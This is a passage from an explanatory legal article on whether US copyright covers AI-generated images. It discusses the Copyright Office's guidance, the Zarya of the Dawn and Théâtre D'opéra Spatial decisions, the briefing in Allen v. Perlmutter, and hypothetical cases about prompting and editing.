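The ruling still matters to applicants who name themselves as the author. Because a machine can't be an author, copyright covers only the parts of a picture that a person authored, and anyone may copy the rest. If a machine could be an author, an original picture from an image generator would be copyrighted regardless of who contributed what, and people would argue only about who owned the copyright.

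### The Copyright Office's test

The U.S. Copyright Office published registration guidance for works containing AI-generated material on 16 March 2023. Its Review Board later quoted the guidance at length in a refusal letter, *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D’opéra Spatial* (2023). The guidance starts from Kaminstein's question of the 1960s, whether a person or a machine conceived and executed the "traditional elements of authorship". Those elements are literary, artistic or musical expression, and selection and arrangement. Examiners answer case by case, according to how the AI tool operates and how the applicant used it.

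If the machine produced all of these elements, the Office refuses registration. If a person also contributed enough, for example by creatively arranging or modifying AI-generated material, the Office registers only that person's contribution.

The guidance compares prompts, the written instructions that users give an AI system, to instructions for a commissioned artist. In its example, a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user chooses the subject and style, but the system chooses the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. A long prompt may be creative enough to have its own copyright, but according to the Office that does not make the user the output's author.

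Applicants must also disclose AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim, unless the amount is too small to matter (*de minimis*). A brief statement that the material was "generated by artificial intelligence" is enough, and applicants needn't list their tools. The Office applies the same rule to other material that an applicant can't claim, so a publisher who registers an old novel with new illustrations has to exclude the novel. A certificate that covered the whole book would mislead judges and competitors about what the publisher owns.

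In January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office restated its position in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments on AI and copyright, about half of them on this subject. It concluded that using AI to assist human creativity does not affect copyright, and that purely AI-generated material has no copyright. For works in between, copyright depends on whether a person had sufficient control over the "expressive elements", such as a picture's composition and lighting, as opposed to the idea behind it. The Office found that prompts alone do not provide that control, given "the functioning of current generally available technology".

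The Office reads the law as requiring control, but its conclusion about prompts is based on the software of January 2025. It could keep the same test and reach a different result for a system that follows instructions more exactly.

The Office also advised that existing law can resolve these questions without new legislation. Most commenters agreed that the law was adequate and that wholly AI-generated material has no copyright, but they disagreed about works that combine human and machine contributions. Many wanted greater clarity. A case-by-case test provides little, so the advice in effect leaves examiners and judges to develop the answer one application at a time.

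The Office has registered many works of this kind. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed by the government's lawyers in January, puts the number at "thousands", compared with the "hundreds" that the Office reported a year earlier. The only source it cites for the number is the 2025 report, which has the older figure. Thousands is also small compared with the roughly half a million applications that the Office examines each year. The figure doesn't show how often the Office has accepted a claim to a generated image, because a registered work may be a human-written book with AI illustrations that the author excluded from the claim.

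### Zarya of the Dawn

Kristina Kashtanova wrote the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and generated its images with Midjourney, a commercial system that turns text prompts into pictures. The Copyright Office registered the book in the autumn of 2022, soon discovered that Kashtanova had not disclosed the use of Midjourney, and began proceedings to cancel the registration. Kashtanova described a process of trial and error involving "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts".

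Robert Kasunic, an associate Register of Copyrights, announced the Office's decision in a letter dated 21 February 2023. As quoted by The Verge, he accepted that Kashtanova was the author of the text and of the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the book's words and pictures, but said the images were "not the product of human authorship". The Office replaced the original registration with a narrower one that left out the images.

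The reasoning resembles the Ninth Circuit's in *Urantia*, which also rested on human selection and arrangement. It gives a comic-book author partial protection. A rival who reprinted whole pages would be copying Kashtanova's text and layout, but someone who sold a single picture from the book as a poster probably would not infringe, because that picture contains neither the words nor the arrangement.

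Kasunic's conclusion about the images depended on how Midjourney responds to prompts. In one example from the correspondence, the prompt was for a happy white bunny with low ears in front of a rainbow. Midjourney returned four quite different rabbits. Several had high ears, one was missing an ear, and the government's lawyers later described at least one as "distinctly unhappy". Managing IP's *Why there’s hope for AI users after Midjourney ruling* suggested that the decision might apply narrowly because it relied on how one system works. That seems right, and the Office's later reference to "current" technology is consistent with it.

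The Office left open the possibility of a claim to some individual images, acknowledging that Kashtanova's edits to them "could provide human authorship". The next applicant had also edited his image, but he claimed copyright in the whole image.

### Théâtre D'opéra Spatial

Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* is a single picture, so he could not claim copyright in text or page layout instead. It won the Colorado State Fair's fine art competition in 2022 and became national news. On 21 September that year, Allen applied to register it, naming himself as the only author and not mentioning AI. The Office knew about his use of Midjourney only because of the publicity, and might well have registered a less famous picture without questions.

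Allen's lawyer then explained how Allen had made the image. He had entered prompts and revisions "at least 624 times", and each time Midjourney produced a grid of four images. At one stage he used its "variations" feature, which generates four more images similar in style and composition to one the user picks. He chose an acceptable result and cropped it out of the grid. In Photoshop he removed a crack in the floor, a deformed tower, a dark scar in the cityscape and a blemish in the sky, and filled the gaps. He then enlarged the picture with another program, Gigapixel AI.

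He would not disclose the prompts. His lawyer compared doing so to explaining a magic trick, which "seems far less impressive" once people know how it works. The Office received only a general description, which listed what the prompts covered: the subject, genre, tone, colors, composition, period style and how lifelike the picture should be.

The examiner offered to consider registering Allen's own contribution if he excluded what Midjourney had generated. Allen declined, and the Office refused the application in December 2022. In June and September 2023, it turned down his two requests for reconsideration. The formal ground was that Allen had claimed the whole picture without excluding the AI-generated material, not that nothing in it could be copyrighted.

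In deciding who authored the Midjourney image, the Review Board found that Allen contributed only the text prompt and that the rest depended on how the software processed it. Midjourney starts from random "noise", like the static on an old television, and uses what it learned from its training data to turn the noise into a picture. The Board compared Allen to Kelley, the painter who planted the wildflower garden in Chicago, because outside forces determined most of what a viewer sees in both works.

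The Board also quoted Judge Howell's ruling against Thaler, issued 18 days earlier, to support the view that copyright depends on "ultimate creative control." Howell had not needed to decide how much control is enough, because Thaler had told the Office that his machine worked autonomously. Her remark is consistent with the Office's test but gives it limited support.

The Office was less consistent about the Photoshop edits. At the first reconsideration, it accepted that they contained enough original authorship to register. The Review Board then wrote that it lacked the information to decide. It noted that Photoshop's content-aware tools can fill an erased area with little or no input from the user, and that sharpening or balancing colors does not normally qualify. The government's lawyers wrote in 2026 that Allen would have received a certificate if he had excluded the Midjourney material,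 although the Board had not decided whether the edits could be registered.

### The arguments in Allen v. Perlmutter

Allen sued in the federal district court in Colorado on 26 September 2024. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reported that he hired Thaler's lawyer, Abbott, in April 2025. Abbott had once told the Copyright Office that people who control an AI would wrongly claim its output as their own. He can represent Allen without contradicting himself, because Allen's position is that the output was his own, but a judge who accepted Abbott's earlier argument would examine Allen's claim more closely.

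Allen asked for summary judgment in August 2025. The government opposed him and asked for judgment in its own favor on 16 January 2026, and Allen replied on 27 February, according to a case page kept by Thaler's side. Edward Lee, a professor who filed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting Allen, told the judge that this was the first federal court to review the Office's test for a work that a person made by prompting.

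The Copyright Office cites the human-authorship requirement that the D.C. Circuit upheld, but Allen's motion calls those references "inapt because this Work has a clear human author". On that view, Thaler lost because he named a machine as the author on his application, and his loss doesn't affect an artist who named himself. Allen also asserts in a footnote that the Copyright Act contains no such requirement, but his main argument doesn't depend on this.

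The government cites *Thaler* as confirmation that the Act requires a human author, including for AI-generated material. It then applies that rule to the Midjourney image inside Allen's picture, instead of asking only whether the application named a person. That step is reasonable, but it rests on *Feist*, which limits copyright to the components of a work that are original to its author. The D.C. Circuit did not have to divide Thaler's picture into components. A judge in Colorado could also fully accept the human-authorship requirement and still find that Allen was the author.

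Allen and the government mostly address different questions about originality. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports Allen's argument that *Feist* requires only a spark of creativity and that nobody could call his picture "garden variety", since it "literally won a state art competition". The government answers that the Office never found the picture insufficiently creative and does not judge artistic merit. That answer is sound, because a picture can be highly original even if it did not originate with the applicant.

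The harder dispute is whether Allen's instructions were expression or only ideas. The government relies on cases about people who hired others to make things. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what her company's software should do but wrote none of the code, and the Ninth Circuit held that she was not an author. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder who supplied a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings was not their author either.

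A third case, *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), had the opposite result. A man collected maps and directed a printing firm "in specific detail" as it combined them. The Third Circuit held that he could be the author, although the printers did the physical work, because they merely carried out his instructions. The court added that the process must be "rote or mechanical transcription".

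These cases suggest asking how much the instructions left for someone else to decide. Prompts for the 2022 version of Midjourney seem to have left a great deal. Midjourney's documentation warned that anything a user left out would be "randomized", and that a request for a party with no cake would probably produce a cake. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye color. The government argues that if one prompt can produce such different pictures, its writer did not determine the expression in any of them.

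The comparison with hired help is imperfect because the courts in the software and floor-plan cases were choosing between people, and someone else was the author of what the claimant had only described. If Allen isn't the author of the Midjourney image, nobody is. He told the Review Board that this would leave a troubling "void of ownership", and the Board replied that the Constitution and the Act exclude some things from copyright and that the Office can't change that. This is a fair reading of the law, but it doesn't remove the difference between Allen's case and the older ones.

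Allen's other main argument is about chance. Like Thaler's petition, it relies on lucky photographs and *Alfred Bell*. The government answers that the copyist in *Alfred Bell* adopted his own slip of the hand, not somebody else's expression. Allen concedes in his motion that picking up one shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

Choosing one image out of hundreds doesn't obviously help Allen's claim either. A photographer who takes 600 frames and keeps one is already the author of all 600, so the choice doesn't create the copyright. If Allen authored none of the candidates, selecting the best one shows judgment, but it is harder to see how it makes him the author.

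The government understates Allen's influence. Its lawyers wrote that at each stage he could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again, and that nothing in the record shows that the first 623 prompts affected the 624th. But their own summary of the facts includes the variations feature, in which the image a user chooses shapes the next four. The user can therefore steer the results, but only loosely, because the software still determines what changes.

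Allen, like Thaler, complains that the "traditional elements of authorship" are undefined, and he accuses the Office of turning a Register's "musings" from 1965 into a legal requirement. The government says the phrase only restates what the Supreme Court said in *Sarony* and *Reid*. IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025) reports that Thaler's academic supporters had called the Office's guidelines unworkable and given Allen's 600 prompts as an example. One refusal is weak evidence of that, since a workable test also produces refusals. The Office's two different responses to the same Photoshop edits are better evidence.

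Two procedural points favor the government. Judges decide for themselves what "author" means, but they normally uphold an agency's findings of fact if the record contains reasonable evidence for them. The government treats the degree of control Midjourney allowed as a question of fact. The judge can also consider only what the Office had before it, which doesn't include the prompts. Allen's court papers describe asking for women in Victorian dresses, space helmets, an audience and a window onto the outside world. The government says he never told the Office he had specified such details. Like Thaler, he may have given his fullest account of his contribution too late.

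Even if Allen wins, he might not get a certificate. His complaint asked the court to order registration, but the government argues that a judge can only send the application back for "renewed consideration". The Office could then refuse it again for a different reason.

The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and Law360's list of coverage on 10 June included no decision.

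### Three pictures of a lighthouse

If somebody typed "a lighthouse in a storm, oil painting" into an image generator and published the first result unchanged, the Copyright Office would refuse to register the picture. *Thaler* would require that refusal if the applicant named the generator as the author. If the applicant named themselves, the refusal would rest on the Office's view that prompts alone do not make the user an author, which no court had endorsed by the time the briefing in Allen's case ended. A judge would probably agree with the Office about a prompt this short, since the user didn't choose the height of the waves or the position of the tower.

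A user who wrote a page of instructions fixing the place, color and lighting of every object would have a stronger claim to authorship, provided the system followed them. That user would look more like the man with the maps in *Andrien*. In Allen's case, the government expressly set aside newer models, released in early 2025, that let people revise an image step by step in plain English. So the Office's position on the 2022 version of Midjourney may not predict how a court would treat an image made with today's tools.

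Suppose the user opens the same output in an editing program, paints a new sky by hand, and adds a ship and a lighthouse keeper. These additions can have a copyright, and the user can register them after excluding the generated parts. Another person could still copy the original tower and waves. If the user had only sharpened the picture and removed a blemish, the Office would probably find too little to register. Allen's repairs fall somewhere between these two cases, so the uncertainty about them matters to other users. It is also unclear whether copyright covers edits made by instruction, such as telling the system to make the ship smaller and move it to the left. The user chose the size and position, but the software redrew the ship.

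The third picture begins as an ink drawing of the lighthouse, which the illustrator uploads to an AI system to be turned into an oil painting. The drawing has been under copyright since the illustrator put it on paper, and uploading it doesn't change that. In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that people keep the copyright in their own work where it remains "perceptible" in the output. The illustrator's tower and rocks are clearly visible in the painting, so someone who copies the painting also copies the drawing. The illustrator could not claim the colors and brushwork that the system added.

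The answer is less certain if the system redraws everything and keeps only the rough layout. A court would have to decide whether the painting contains the illustrator's expression or only the idea of a lighthouse on a rock, which anyone may use. Judges already face that question when one artist borrows from another, and they have no formula for it.
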